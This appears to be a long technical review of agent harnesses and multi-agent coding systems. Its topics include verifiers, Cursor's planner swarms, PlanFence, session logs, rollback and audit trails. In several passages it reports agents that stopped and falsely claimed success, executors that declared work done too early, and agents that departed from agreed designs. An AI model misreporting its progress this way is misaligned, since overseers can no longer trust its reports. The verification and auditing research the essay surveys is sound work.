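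This explains why Opus needed fewer rounds than Qwen, but not why it used fewer tokens than in Claude Code, where it had no auditor to pay for. The likely reason is that an agent rereads its whole history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a session of 100 steps processes

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05 million tokens.

Five fresh sessions of 20 steps each process

5 × 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1.05 million tokens.

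This ignores compaction and the text handed to each new session, but it shows how much splitting the work can save. If most subtasks succeed the first time, splitting saves more tokens than the audits use. If the executor has to repeat many of them, as Qwen apparently did, the extra rounds cancel the saving. In one Minesweeper task, Qwen's token use went from 6 million to 97 million.

### What caused the improvement

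The WeaveBench comparison isolates the contribution of the whole harness, which combines task-state management with fresh contexts, written contracts, audits, repeated attempts and a much larger budget. For WeaveBench, Ma and colleagues also added a tool for saving screenshots, which some tasks require as evidence, and they do not specify whether the baseline had it. They write that the comparison isolates the contribution of managing the task state, but neither the main paper nor its appendices contain an ablation that separates any of these factors.

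Results on the games tasks suggest that persistence was important. Qwen's average score rose from 0.524 to 0.733 with the harness, and about 97% of this increase came from six tasks on which it had scored 0.04 or less without it. On those six, Qwen used an average of 6 million tokens without the harness, about half as many as on the other 11 tasks, and 43 million with it.

A plain agent that started again whenever it stopped might have recovered some of those six. Testing this would require giving Claude Code the same number of tokens and restarting it without an audit or a task record. Another run with the record but no auditor would show what the audits add.

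The harness did better on Terminal-Bench with fewer tokens, so more computation can't be the whole explanation. A larger budget also wouldn't have helped the agent that was stuck on the Wireshark dialog.

In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) test one kind of extra effort more strictly. They adapted LongHorizon-Harness's official code to four other benchmarks and gave it the same action limit as the baseline, with every auditor inspection of the environment counting toward that limit. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with a simple agent that reads its full history.

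| Benchmark | Qwen 3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) | +9.7 | +10.5 | +2.2 |
| LOCA-Bench (office and data work) | +9.0 | −2.1 | +1.5 |
| RCA-100 (finding the cause of software faults) | +1.9 | +1.9 | −1.0 |
| ClinDiag (medical diagnosis) | +1.7 | +2.7 | −1.3 |

The harness usually helped, but the median gain was only about two points. Luo and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they used different tasks and a different baseline from Ma and colleagues, so this is not a failed replication. Still, it suggests that a company should not expect the 29-point gain on WeaveBench to carry over to other work. Luo and colleagues think the harness is less suited to diagnosis, where progress consists of uncertain inferences that an auditor can't confirm by inspecting a file.

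Other experiments test individual parts of similar systems. In a rival method by Luo and colleagues, the agent updates a record of the situation after every step, and a second call to the same model checks the update against what the agent has observed. Removing this check lowered Qwen's success by 14.9 points on ALFWorld and 11.8 on LOCA-Bench, but by less than one point on medical diagnosis. This is good evidence for checking what enters a record, although the checker reads past observations instead of inspecting the environment. The full method also used five times as many tokens as the simple agent on RCA-100, nearly half of them for checking.

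*VeriHarness* (2026) offers some support for separate contexts. It uses one investigator to settle points on which candidate answers disagree and another to challenge points on which they agree. Putting both investigators in one context cost less but lowered the score on every benchmark. However, this comparison is about separating two checkers from each other, not separating a checker from the agent that does the work.

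The manager can also do harm by leaving information out of the task state. In *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), one copy of a small model, gpt-oss-20b, kept the task state, and another chose actions from it. When the record was incomplete, the second copy could not recover the missing information. When the benchmark supplied a correct record, the second copy did better than a single model reading the full history. An executor in LongHorizon-Harness is partly protected from this because it also receives the original task and can inspect the computer, but it can't look up what happened in a discarded transcript.

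### StructAgent

A month before LongHorizon-Harness, *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) described a similar system for operating desktop programs. A planner picks the next subgoal, an actor attempts it, and a verifier decides whether it succeeded. The shared state lists requirements, useful values such as file paths, and evidence. Each requirement is pending, verified or invalidated, and only the verifier can change its status. The invalidated status is useful because a later action may undo earlier work, for example by overwriting a file.

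StructAgent relies more on ordinary code for its checks. The verifier can request one of seven kinds of probe, including searching a file for a pattern, reading spreadsheet cells and running a shell command from a read-only list. If the probe gives a clear yes or no, that result overrides the model's judgement of the screen; otherwise, the model's judgement stands. When the planner declares the whole task done, a final auditor that has not seen the planner's reasoning tries to refute the claim. One task was to fill in 21 conference cities in a spreadsheet. The auditor rejected the claim when only eight were present, and the agent then completed the table.

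Wu and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld-Verified, an earlier set of desktop tasks.

| Model | Model alone | Best rival harness tested | StructAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0% | 43.3% (OS-Symphony) | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.6% | 60.2% (Agent S3) | 62.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 75.2% | – | 78.9% |

The middle column matters most for the argument about task state. According to Wu and colleagues, neither rival has a shared record of progress that a verifier controls, yet each comes within four points of StructAgent. Most of the improvement over the model alone may therefore come from features the harnesses have in common. Agent S3 beat StructAgent 54.0% to 44.5% with Qwen3.5-27B on tasks involving several programs, where a record of progress should be especially useful. The gain was also small for MiniMax-M3, which was already strong on its own.

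StructAgent's lead could also come from its memory of plans and methods from earlier runs, and from its special commands for editing documents, spreadsheets and slides. Its success rate on office tasks with Qwen3.5-27B rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, and the editing commands may account for much of that increase.

No experiment removes the shared state or the rule that only the verifier can update it. The appendix with "Ablations" in its title only breaks down results by program. Wu and colleagues also tried the system in Minecraft, where the one component they varied was the order in which the planner consults its memories. Using both memory sources together raised successes on iron-tool tasks from none to 11 of 17, but this doesn't show whether verification helps.

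LongHorizon-Harness also tests its verifier, which uses probes, against one that sees only screenshots, on 354 finished runs. Recall, the share of successful runs that the verifier accepted, was 0.81 with probes and 0.67 with screenshots alone. Precision, the share of accepted runs that had succeeded, was about the same. In a separate review of 100 cases where the two verifiers disagreed, the one with probes was right in 63 and the screenshot verifier in 31, with six unclear. The probes therefore mainly helped the verifier recognise finished work that a screenshot does not show, and did less to help it expose false claims.

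Wu and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*, of 0.76 for the verifier with probes. Precision follows from

*P* = F1 × *R* / (2*R* − F1) = 0.76 × 0.81 / (1.62 − 0.76) ≈ 0.72.

So more than a quarter of the runs that this verifier accepted had failed. When Wu and colleagues examined 83 failed runs, they attributed 30% mainly to the verifier, 30% to the planner and 33% to the actor. The verifier sometimes accepted weak evidence or failed to detect that a later action had undone a verified step. Either mistake leaves unfinished work marked as done, which was the most damaging kind of error in the procurement test.

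## Dividing work between planners and workers: Cursor's coding agents

LongHorizon-Harness runs one executor at a time, and only its manager can change the plan. When hundreds of agents work on the same program at once, the harness needs rules for which agents may change the plan and how the others learn of the changes. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, tried six designs for this. Its engineer Wilson Lin described them in three posts during 2026.

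A delegation boundary is the set of limits within which one agent works for another. It has five parts. If an agent buying 40 laptops has a second agent collect the quotes, the boundary might be:

- goal: three dated quotes for 40 laptops;
- context: the specification and the list of approved suppliers;
- tools: email and a web browser;
- authority: it may ask for prices but not accept an offer;
- report back: the quotes and anything unexpected, such as a long delivery time.

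Cursor's early designs failed mainly on authority, because either too many agents could change the plan or none could change it in time.

### A plan that every agent could change

Lin began with a single agent, Claude Opus 4.5. He had it write a plan for a web browser and kept telling it to continue, but it lost track of the work and often stopped and claimed success. He then had an agent draw up a graph of tasks and manually started other agents on those tasks. The work went faster, but the agents could not share what they had learned.

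Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes Cursor's first design with several agents, in which all agents had equal status and shared one file that showed who was doing what. To change the file, an agent had to take a lock, which gave it the sole right to write while the others waited. Some agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or wrote to the file without it. Twenty agents completed about as much work as two or three.

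A single lock puts a ceiling on a team of any size. If each task requires the lock for a fraction *f* of the time an agent spends on it, then

throughput ≤ 1/*f* times that of one agent.

A ceiling of two or three would mean that agents held the lock for between a third and a half of their working time.

Lin replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control, in which agents read the file freely, but a write fails if the file has changed since the agent read it, and the agent has to read it again. This removed the waiting and protected the file, but still no agent was responsible for the plan. Each agent chose its own tasks. Most chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts of the browser. Optimistic concurrency control can't detect unclaimed tasks because it only checks for conflicting writes.

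Locks can work under other conditions. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 equal agents at Anthropic wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. The project cost just under $20,000. Each lock covered one task instead of the whole plan, and Git prevented two agents from claiming the same task. Much of the plan came from the test suite, since every failing test was a separate piece of work.

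When the agents began compiling the kernel, which is one large task, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile a random majority of the files, so that each agent met different bugs in the rest. Agents with equal roles could share a plan as long as something outside them divided up the work. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) also reports that a shared task record and leases, which are temporary claims on a task, together cut the share of completed work that duplicated a teammate's from 78% to zero.

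### Giving the plan an owner

Cursor's next design had four roles, as Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases*. A planner wrote out the approach and the deliverables. An executor took responsibility for completing the plan and gave tasks to workers. When the executor finished, a judge decided whether to run another round. With one agent responsible for the whole job, many of the coordination problems went away. But the plan was fixed during each round, so some agents kept going in a direction that had already proved wrong. Each round also took as long as its slowest worker.

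Lin then let the executor do the planning, so that it could change course at any time. He dropped the judge because agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to the end. The executor also had to research, start and check workers, review and edit code, merge changes, and decide when the job was done. It began to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself and claim completion too early. Lin attributes these problems to the executor having too many roles, and it was also once again the only judge of its own work.

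The next design divides the plan among several planners. A root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can assign part of the goal to a subplanner, which takes responsibility for that part and can divide it further. A worker receives one task, works on its own copy of the code and does not communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it writes a handoff that covers what it did, where it departed from the task, and any concerns or findings. The harness delivers the handoff to the planner that assigned the task.

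This gives every part of the plan one owner at a time. A worker that discovers a problem can't change the plan, but its handoff goes to an agent that can. The handoff is the worker's own account, and unlike in LongHorizon-Harness, no auditor checks it against the code. Lin's two posts differ on whether a judge remained in this design.

With this design, the agents worked on the browser for a week and made about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) per hour at the peak. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Lin told Willison that about 2,000 agents ran at once and that, after a run started, the operator could only stop it, not steer it.

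### Why Cursor removed the integrator

At first, every worker's changes went through an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts with other changes. With hundreds of workers, the integrator became a bottleneck. At 1,000 commits per hour, a single integrator would have 3.6 seconds for each. Lin removed it and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves.

Lin also dropped the rule that every commit had to be fully correct. Under that rule, a single typo could halt the whole system, because many agents would leave their own tasks and get in each other's way trying to fix it. Without the rule, small errors appeared and other agents soon fixed them. Lin says the error rate stayed low and steady, but he gives no measurements. He suggests a separate branch of the code where an agent regularly cleans up a snapshot before release.

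### What outsiders found in the browser

The first post linked to the browser's code, and outsiders soon tried it. On 16 January, embedding-shapes, a blogger, reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) that compiling it produced 34 errors and that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. Three days later, after Cursor had added build instructions, Willison reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), a blog post with the same title as Lin's, that he had got the browser to run. Google's home page and his own site were legible but had obvious flaws, such as a huge plus sign floating near a button.

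Both results are compatible with Lin's policy on errors, but they show its drawback. If most versions contain some error, a user needs to know which version works, and Cursor didn't identify one in its announcement. The company made modest claims about quality. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Cursor's chief executive as writing that the browser "kind of works". One of the company's engineers said he wouldn't give up Chrome for it.

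The code was also hard to maintain. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm sees. It estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. The score came from a tool the firm sells, which measures the structure of the code, not how well the browser displays pages.

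Some faults came from the instructions. Lin wanted a browser built from scratch, but the agents used existing libraries for parts of it, including one for page layout. One agent brought in a ready-made JavaScript engine because other agents had not finished theirs. Lin had never specified which libraries were off limits, so he had unintentionally left that choice to the agents. He listed the forbidden libraries in a later run.

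It is also unclear whether the project needed a swarm. Later that month, Willison reported that one engineer working with one agent had built a solid basic browser renderer in three days, using 20,000 lines of code. Cursor's browser had over a million lines and attempted more, so the two are not equivalent, but Cursor did not report what a single agent could have done with the same budget.

### Conflicts between planners

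In a tree of planners, each planner owns a slice of the work, but some questions belong to two slices. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, calls one result "split-brain design", where two planners unaware of each other build the same thing in different ways. In the newest swarm, planners must settle design questions before they delegate, and make sure that no two branches of the tree decide the same question.

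Planners that know about each other may keep reversing each other's changes. The swarm now records decisions in shared design documents. Code that relies on a decision references the document, and the compiler checks the reference. If two documents contradict each other, another agent reconciles them, and the references show which code has to change.

Cursor also wrote its own version control system, which can handle peaks of about 1,000 commits per second. When two changes conflict, a neutral agent merges them. In January, Lin wrote that workers could handle conflicts themselves, but he now reports that they tend to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. Unlike the old integrator, the merging agent acts only when there is a conflict, so other changes don't have to queue for it.

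Workers also gained some authority. They can flag a file that has grown too large, which blocks new commits to it until another agent has split it up. They can also change core code outside their task if they leave a comment explaining why. Any code that depends on the old version then fails to compile, and the agent responsible for that code finds the comment.

Finally, Lin brought back independent review. Some reviewers see the worker's whole transcript, some only its output, and some only the code, and they run on different models. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss only

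0.3³ = 2.7%.

If the reviewers all miss the same errors, the figure stays at 30%. Varying what reviewers see should bring the result closer to the first case. Lin suspects that review contributed a lot to the quality of the new runs, but he did not test the swarm without review.

The table shows how the delegation boundary changed. Both versions of the shared file had the same boundary, so they share a row.

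| Design | Goal | Context | Tools | Authority | Report back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | Any task the agent picks | The code and the shared file | Coding tools | Any agent can change the plan | A status in the shared file |
| Planner, executor, workers and judge | Worker: one task | Worker: mainly its task | Executor: can start workers | Planner sets the plan; judge can order another round | Workers to the executor |
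| Continuous executor | Executor: the whole project | Executor: everything | Executor: coding tools and starting workers | Executor can revise the plan and declare it finished | Workers to the executor |
| Recursive planners | Planner: a slice; worker: one task | Worker: its task and its own copy of the code | Planner: creates tasks but does not code | Planner can revise or divide its slice | One handoff to the planner that set the task |
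| Newest swarm | Planner: a slice; worker: one task | Adds design documents and a guide that agents write for their successors | Worker: can also flag oversized files | Planners settle shared questions; workers can make explained changes outside their task | Adds comments and design documents that other agents read |

### Rebuilding SQLite

Lin compared the old and new swarms by having each recreate SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no internet access and could not see the original code or its tests. The score was the share of correct answers on a test suite the agents did not know about, which contained millions of database queries.

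After four hours, the new swarm scored between 73% and 85% with four combinations of models, and the old swarm scored between 11% and 77%. All four new runs eventually reached 100%. So did the old swarm with Claude Fable 5 as planner, but its database engine had 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 for the new swarm's. That difference matters to anyone who has to maintain or audit the code, but a hidden test of correct answers would not measure it.

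The two runs with Grok 4.5 show how the old swarm wasted effort. It made 68,000 commits in about two hours and had more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Lin paused it. The new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. It made only about 970 commits in the first two hours, or one every seven seconds, so a system built to handle 1,000 commits per second can't explain its better result. The old swarm divided the program into 54 packages, three of them for the same SQL functions, while the new one ended up with nine.

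The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the full list of costs for the new swarm.

| Planner | Workers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own, cheaper model. Lin argues that only a few decisions in a large task need the best model, and that cheaper workers can follow a detailed plan. Workers cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run and $411 in the run with Opus as planner, a factor of about 23. The Decoder puts this down almost entirely to price, but its own figures suggest otherwise. The first run used 14.7 billion tokens and the second 2.6 billion. If workers had a similar share of the tokens in both, then

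5.7 (fewer tokens) × 4.0 (lower price per token) ≈ 23.

The number of tokens therefore mattered at least as much as the price. One run of each combination isn't enough to tell whether the planner, the workers or chance kept the number low. A stronger planner didn't guarantee cheaper work. Fable 5 used far fewer planning tokens than Opus, but its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus's workers.

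This comparison is better evidence than the browser because both swarms had the same task, models and time. But the new swarm differed from the old one in many ways, and Lin did not test the effect of removing any feature. He also left out GPT-5.6 Sol, which went into runaway spirals that he had no time to fix, so the harness does not suit every model without adjustment. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it sells Composer and its new owner, SpaceX, is behind Grok. Finally, a precise manual and a program with known answers made the task unusually favourable for a swarm.

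### One agent or several on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the kind of comparison that is missing from Cursor's posts. They tested a single agent against four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose answers the system simply joins together;
- a central coordinator that assigns work and checks the results;
- peers that debate with each other;
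- a hybrid of coordinator and peers.

The later version of the study covers 260 combinations of team, model and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every design had the same tools, prompts and limit on total steps, so each agent in a team had fewer steps.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Central coordinator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
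| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 0% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50% |

Central coordination produced a large gain only in finance, where agents could study news, company filings and operations separately before the coordinator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, where each step depends on the one before, all four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. One agent would look up a recipe, another would check an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did useful work. Agents that debated as peers did slightly better than a single agent at web research and office work.

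Kim and colleagues also studied how errors spread. They report that errors grew 17.2-fold with independent agents, whose mistakes went straight into the joint answer, and 4.4-fold with a coordinator, which could compare results first. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' transcripts, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The failure rate itself rose from 53.4% for a single agent to 63.0% for independent agents, a factor of 1.18, and hardly changed with a coordinator. In the study's statistical model, error growth did not significantly predict success after accounting for other features of the team.

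The study's best-known rule is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. The rule fits PlanCraft, but on Terminal-Bench a single agent scored well below 45% and adding a coordinator still worsened results. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that the statistical term behind the rule is not significant after Kim and colleagues' own correction for results that cluster by benchmark. The related term that remains significant shows only that teams tend to do well on tasks where a single agent does well. Whether a task divides into independent parts seems a better guide than the 45% threshold.

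These results don't transfer directly to Cursor's swarm. Kim and colleagues' runs averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens, while Cursor's SQLite runs used billions. Lin thinks a swarm works mainly because no agent has to keep the whole project in its context. That advantage can hardly appear in a task that fits easily into one context window. On the two programming benchmarks, each combination had only 20 tasks, so individual scores could be off by about 20 percentage points.

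Larger teams also put more work into coordination. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the team from 1 to 32 agents on web development tasks and found that tokens per agent were lowest at about eight. This doesn't make eight the best size, since total tokens kept rising and tokens per agent can fall just because some agents have little to do.

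### Later tests of the same question

Later studies have mostly reanalysed or extended this work instead of repeating it in full. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalysed 18 of Kim and colleagues' comparisons on the two programming benchmarks and found that the team failed to beat the single agent in 13. Across eight studies that compared teams with a single model given several attempts or a matched budget, teams failed to beat the single model in 74% of 474 comparisons. Many of these comparisons tested debates about a question, not the division of a large program, and most of the studies were designed as sceptical audits.

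A theoretical argument also favours the single agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, consider a correct answer *Y*, a full context *C* and a message *M* that an agent writes from that context. The message can't contain more information about the answer than the context does:

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*).

So an ideal reader with the whole context does at least as well as one that sees only the message. But real models often use long contexts badly, so a short, well-chosen task description may be more useful to them than everything the planner has read. Cursor's design depends on this, though Lin has not tested it separately.

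Experiments with two agents support his concern about split-brain design. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of programming requests that affected the same code in conflicting ways but could both be satisfied. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent with both requests succeeded in 62% of cases, while two agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, succeeded in 16%. Telling them about each other didn't help significantly, and letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. Some agents read their messages too late, and others agreed on a design and then did something else. In *CooperBench* (2026), which has over 600 tasks, agents working together had success rates about 30% lower on average than one agent doing both jobs.

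Naming a leader isn't enough to fix this. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) gave teams an eight-step invoice calculation. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine out of ten runs, but teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten. Each time, the error occurred between the tax and formatting steps, where the agents had discussed when to round the figures but never agreed. In other tasks, telling one agent in its prompt that it was the coordinator did not reliably improve success, and no more messages flowed through that agent than through the others. Cursor's harness enforces the planner's role by giving workers their tasks only through a planner and sending their handoffs back to it.

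## Stored plans, session logs and audit

An agent that takes over another agent's plan usually receives the plan without the facts behind it. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives an example in which the second agent makes a mistake even though it reads the latest version of every record. A planner reads version 3 of a customer's requirement and stores a plan to ship the order. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4, but no agent replaces the plan. A second agent fetches the latest plan and the latest requirement, follows the plan and ships the cancelled order.

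Checking each record for a newer version can't catch this, because both records are the latest versions and only the connection between them is out of date. The same mistake can happen in the laptop purchase. If the supplier replaces its €48,000 quote with one for €52,000, an agent can have the new quote and still follow a plan based on the old one. A receipt wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it proves that an agent chose a supplier but not which quote the agent used.

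Stored plans and logs help an agent continue its work. Others must also rely on them later to work out what the agent did and why. A record can be good for one of these purposes and poor for the other.

### Checking a plan's inputs

Chen and colleagues built PlanFence, which checks a stored plan just before any action that the developer has marked as protected, such as shipping an order. For each input *x* that matters to the action *a*, it compares three versions:

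- *F*ₐ(*x*), the version behind the plan;
- *C*ₐ(*x*), the version the acting agent now holds;
- *H*(*x*), the current version according to the input's owner, the only agent that may change it.

The agent's memory is current if *C*ₐ(*x*) = *H*(*x*) for every input. The plan has what Chen and colleagues call derivation currency if

*F*ₐ(*x*) = *H*(*x*) for every input *x* that the developer has declared.

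In the shipping example, *F* is version 3, while *C* and *H* are both version 4, so the memory is current but the plan is outdated. An agent can also receive a plan made from version 4 while its own copy of the requirement is still version 3. PlanFence allows the action only if all three versions match.

Whenever an agent stores a plan, the application's code attaches the identifiers of the records it gave the model. PlanFence finds *F* by following these links back, through any intermediate records such as a review of the requirement, to the declared inputs. It then requests the current version from each owner. If something has changed, it fetches the new version where necessary, requests a new plan and checks again. It blocks the action if the second check also fails, if a record is missing, or if two branches lead to different versions of the same input.

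PlanFence never asks the model what it relied on, so errors in the model's account of its own reasoning can't affect the check. But the links show only which records the model received, not which ones it used. The developer also has to declare the right inputs, because PlanFence ignores changes to undeclared ones. Declaring every input is safe but causes more replanning and more blocked actions.

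A plan made from the right versions of its inputs can still be bad. In a control test where no input changed, two of 30 recorded decisions were wrong.

### What the check caught and what it cost

Chen and colleagues first ran 30 workflows with no check. Only three of the acting agents had an outdated copy of the requirement, but 28 of the plans were based on the original version. In 15 runs, the agent had the revised requirement but still took the wrong action. The researchers defined their measure of stale plans after looking at these runs, so they treat the result as motivation rather than a test.

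The cleanest experiment used an existing validator, S-Bus, which tracks what each session has read. When the same session made the plan and carried it out, S-Bus detected all 30 changes to the requirement. After a handoff it detected none, because the new session had never read the old version. When given the versions the plan was based on, S-Bus again detected all 30, so its checking logic was adequate but it had lacked a record of the plan's inputs. PlanFence recovered those versions from the plan itself and detected 29 changes; the remaining trial timed out during start-up.

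In a live test, five agents running the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B handled 30 tasks involving reservations, order fulfilment and software deployment. In each task, the requirement changed once between the plan and the action. The agents completed all 30 tasks with PlanFence and all 30 with a rival design that keeps every record and its links in one central store, but none when they only refreshed their memory.

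The zero comes from a harsh baseline in which the agents fetched the new requirement after choosing an action. In another version, the executor received the new requirement first and chose the right action in 28 of the 30 tasks. Every task still failed, because a later auditing agent used outdated information and undid the correct action. PlanFence also passed the checked inputs to the auditing agent, which accounts for part of its advantage.

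The method fails when relevant requirements change very frequently. When the relevant requirement changed twice a second during a simulated two-second replanning delay, both PlanFence and the central store blocked all 30 trials. Changes to unrelated records at the same rate blocked none. An input can also change between the check and the action taking effect, which happened once in the live runs.

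An agent can learn of changes in two ways. The owners can announce every change to all the other agents, or the acting agent can ask when it is ready to act. Chen and colleagues estimate the message traffic per protected action as

announcing: ρ(*N* − 1)*c*ₕ

asking: ν*d*(*c*ᵣ + *c*ₑ),

where ρ is the number of changes per action, *N* the number of agents, *d* the number of declared inputs and ν the number of rounds of checking. The *c* terms are message sizes. Only the cost of announcing grows with ρ.

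Replays with delays recorded on mobile networks fit this pattern. As the rate rose from one change per four actions to 16 changes per action, the typical wait per action stayed between 143 and 237 milliseconds with PlanFence but grew from 52 to 1,196 milliseconds with announcements. Announcements were as fast as PlanFence or faster up to about one change per action. For comparison, one model call took about 600 milliseconds. The next table shows results at roughly four changes per action, where each method carried out all 330 actions on current inputs.

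| Method | Wait per action | Traffic per action |
|---|---|---|
| PlanFence | 231 ms | 8.1 KiB |
| Asking about every shared record | 258 ms | 16.4 KiB |
| Announcing every change | 403 ms | 23.5 KiB |
| Central store | 509 ms | 15.6 KiB |

Each of these actions depended on one of eight shared records. When an action depended on all eight, PlanFence had no advantage over asking about everything.

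### A session log kept outside the harness

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service from 2026 that protects the history of the whole run, whereas PlanFence protects only the plan. The service separates an agent into three parts: the session, an append-only log of everything that happened; the harness; and the sandbox, an isolated environment where Claude runs code and edits files.

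At first, Anthropic kept all three in one container, a packaged environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. A harness bug, a network fault and a failed container also looked the same from outside, so an engineer had to tell them apart by opening a shell inside the container, which often held a customer's data.

A harness crash is less serious when the session log is stored outside the harness. The harness writes each event to the log as it works. If it crashes, the service starts a new harness with the session's identifier, and the new harness reads the log and continues from the last event. If the sandbox fails instead, the harness receives an error, as it would from any broken tool, and Claude can decide to try again in a new container.

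Suppose the harness sends the order for 40 laptops and crashes before it logs the supplier's confirmation. If a new harness finds no confirmation and repeats the order, it will bring the total to 80. Anthropic doesn't discuss this case. The usual remedy is to make such actions idempotent, so that repeating one has no further effect. For instance, the supplier could reject a second order with the same order number. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (United Nations University, July 2026), Liu treats idempotence as a precondition for resuming interrupted work.

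The log also preserves text that a summarised context loses. Compaction discards text before anyone knows what later steps will need. In Managed Agents, compaction can still shorten what Claude sees, but the original events stay in the log. The harness can fetch any stretch of them, such as the events just before a particular action, and reorganise them before passing them to Claude. In the laptop purchase, the reply "request received" would remain in the log even if the summary contained only "approval obtained", but the agent would have to doubt the summary before it checked the log.

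Anthropic reports that the median time before a session produces its first token fell by about 60%, and the 95th percentile fell by more than 90%, because containers now start only when a session needs one. It gives no figures on how often crashed sessions recover or on whether agents finish more tasks with the log than without it.

### Restoring files and databases

Reading a log tells a new harness what the agent changed, but it doesn't reverse the changes. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, describe a system that can reverse some of them. Planarian saves statepoints, which are restorable versions of the agent's environment at one moment, and offers three operations:

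- snapshot saves a new statepoint;
- rollback returns to an earlier one;
- fork starts a separate branch from one, so that the agent can try alternatives in parallel.

Saving the local part is fairly simple. Planarian waits for running tool calls to finish, freezes the sandbox, and stores the changes to its files and its programs' memory.

Remote services are harder to roll back, since most can't save a copy of their state on request. Planarian therefore places a proxy between the agent and the service that records how to undo each change. Before the agent updates a database, the proxy saves the old values of the affected rows, and afterwards it records the keys of any new rows. To roll back, it works backwards from the latest change, restoring old values and deleting new rows. The proxy rejects any request it can't undo.

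Planarian keeps the agent's context after a restore and adds a note describing the restored state and what happened after that point on earlier attempts. Without the note, the model would have a history containing changes that no longer exist.

Guo and colleagues measured the added time by replaying recorded runs. The last column shows the added time for a simpler method that copies everything at each snapshot.

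| Tasks | Added time with Planarian | Added time with full copies |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 software build and configuration tasks | Under 3% | 59% |
| 50 database tasks, with local and remote state | 3% | – |

The overhead is low partly because Planarian saves state while the agent waits for the model's next reply.

It is less clear whether rollback makes agents more successful. Guo and colleagues tested this on three computer games by letting an agent that had died return to an earlier statepoint. Within 100 steps, this agent scored 15 times as much in Mario as an agent without Planarian, and 1.4 times as much in Flappy Bird and in a simplified Minecraft. But an agent that had snapshots and could not roll back also beat the agent without Planarian, perhaps because snapshots affect a game's timing, so rollback does not explain the whole gain. For the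 office and programming work, the study reports time but not success.

The prototype's proxy handles only database commands, and Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else is changing the same data. In a shared purchasing system, restoring old values could overwrite another user's later entry. Some actions also can't be fully undone. For example, a company can cancel an order if the supplier agrees, but the supplier will still know that the order was placed.

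Undoing actions is useful for planning but complicates auditing, because the undone actions still took place. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that a rollback usually removes the abandoned steps from the session history. They recommend keeping the audit log in a separate store that the agent can't modify. They also cite an experiment showing that a rollback can be incomplete. Model servers often cache their processing of earlier text, and leftovers in that cache from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the attempt's text.

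### Four questions for an auditor

Suppose an auditor examines the laptop order six months later. They will need more than one record to establish what happened, what information the agent acted on, whose authority it acted under, and whether anyone checked the result.

| Question | Session log | Plan with recorded inputs | Audit report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Yes, for events that passed through the harness | No, only what an agent intended | Only the state that the auditor found |
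| On what information? | Partly; it shows what the model had received | Yes, for the inputs that the application recorded | Only the evidence that the auditor cites |
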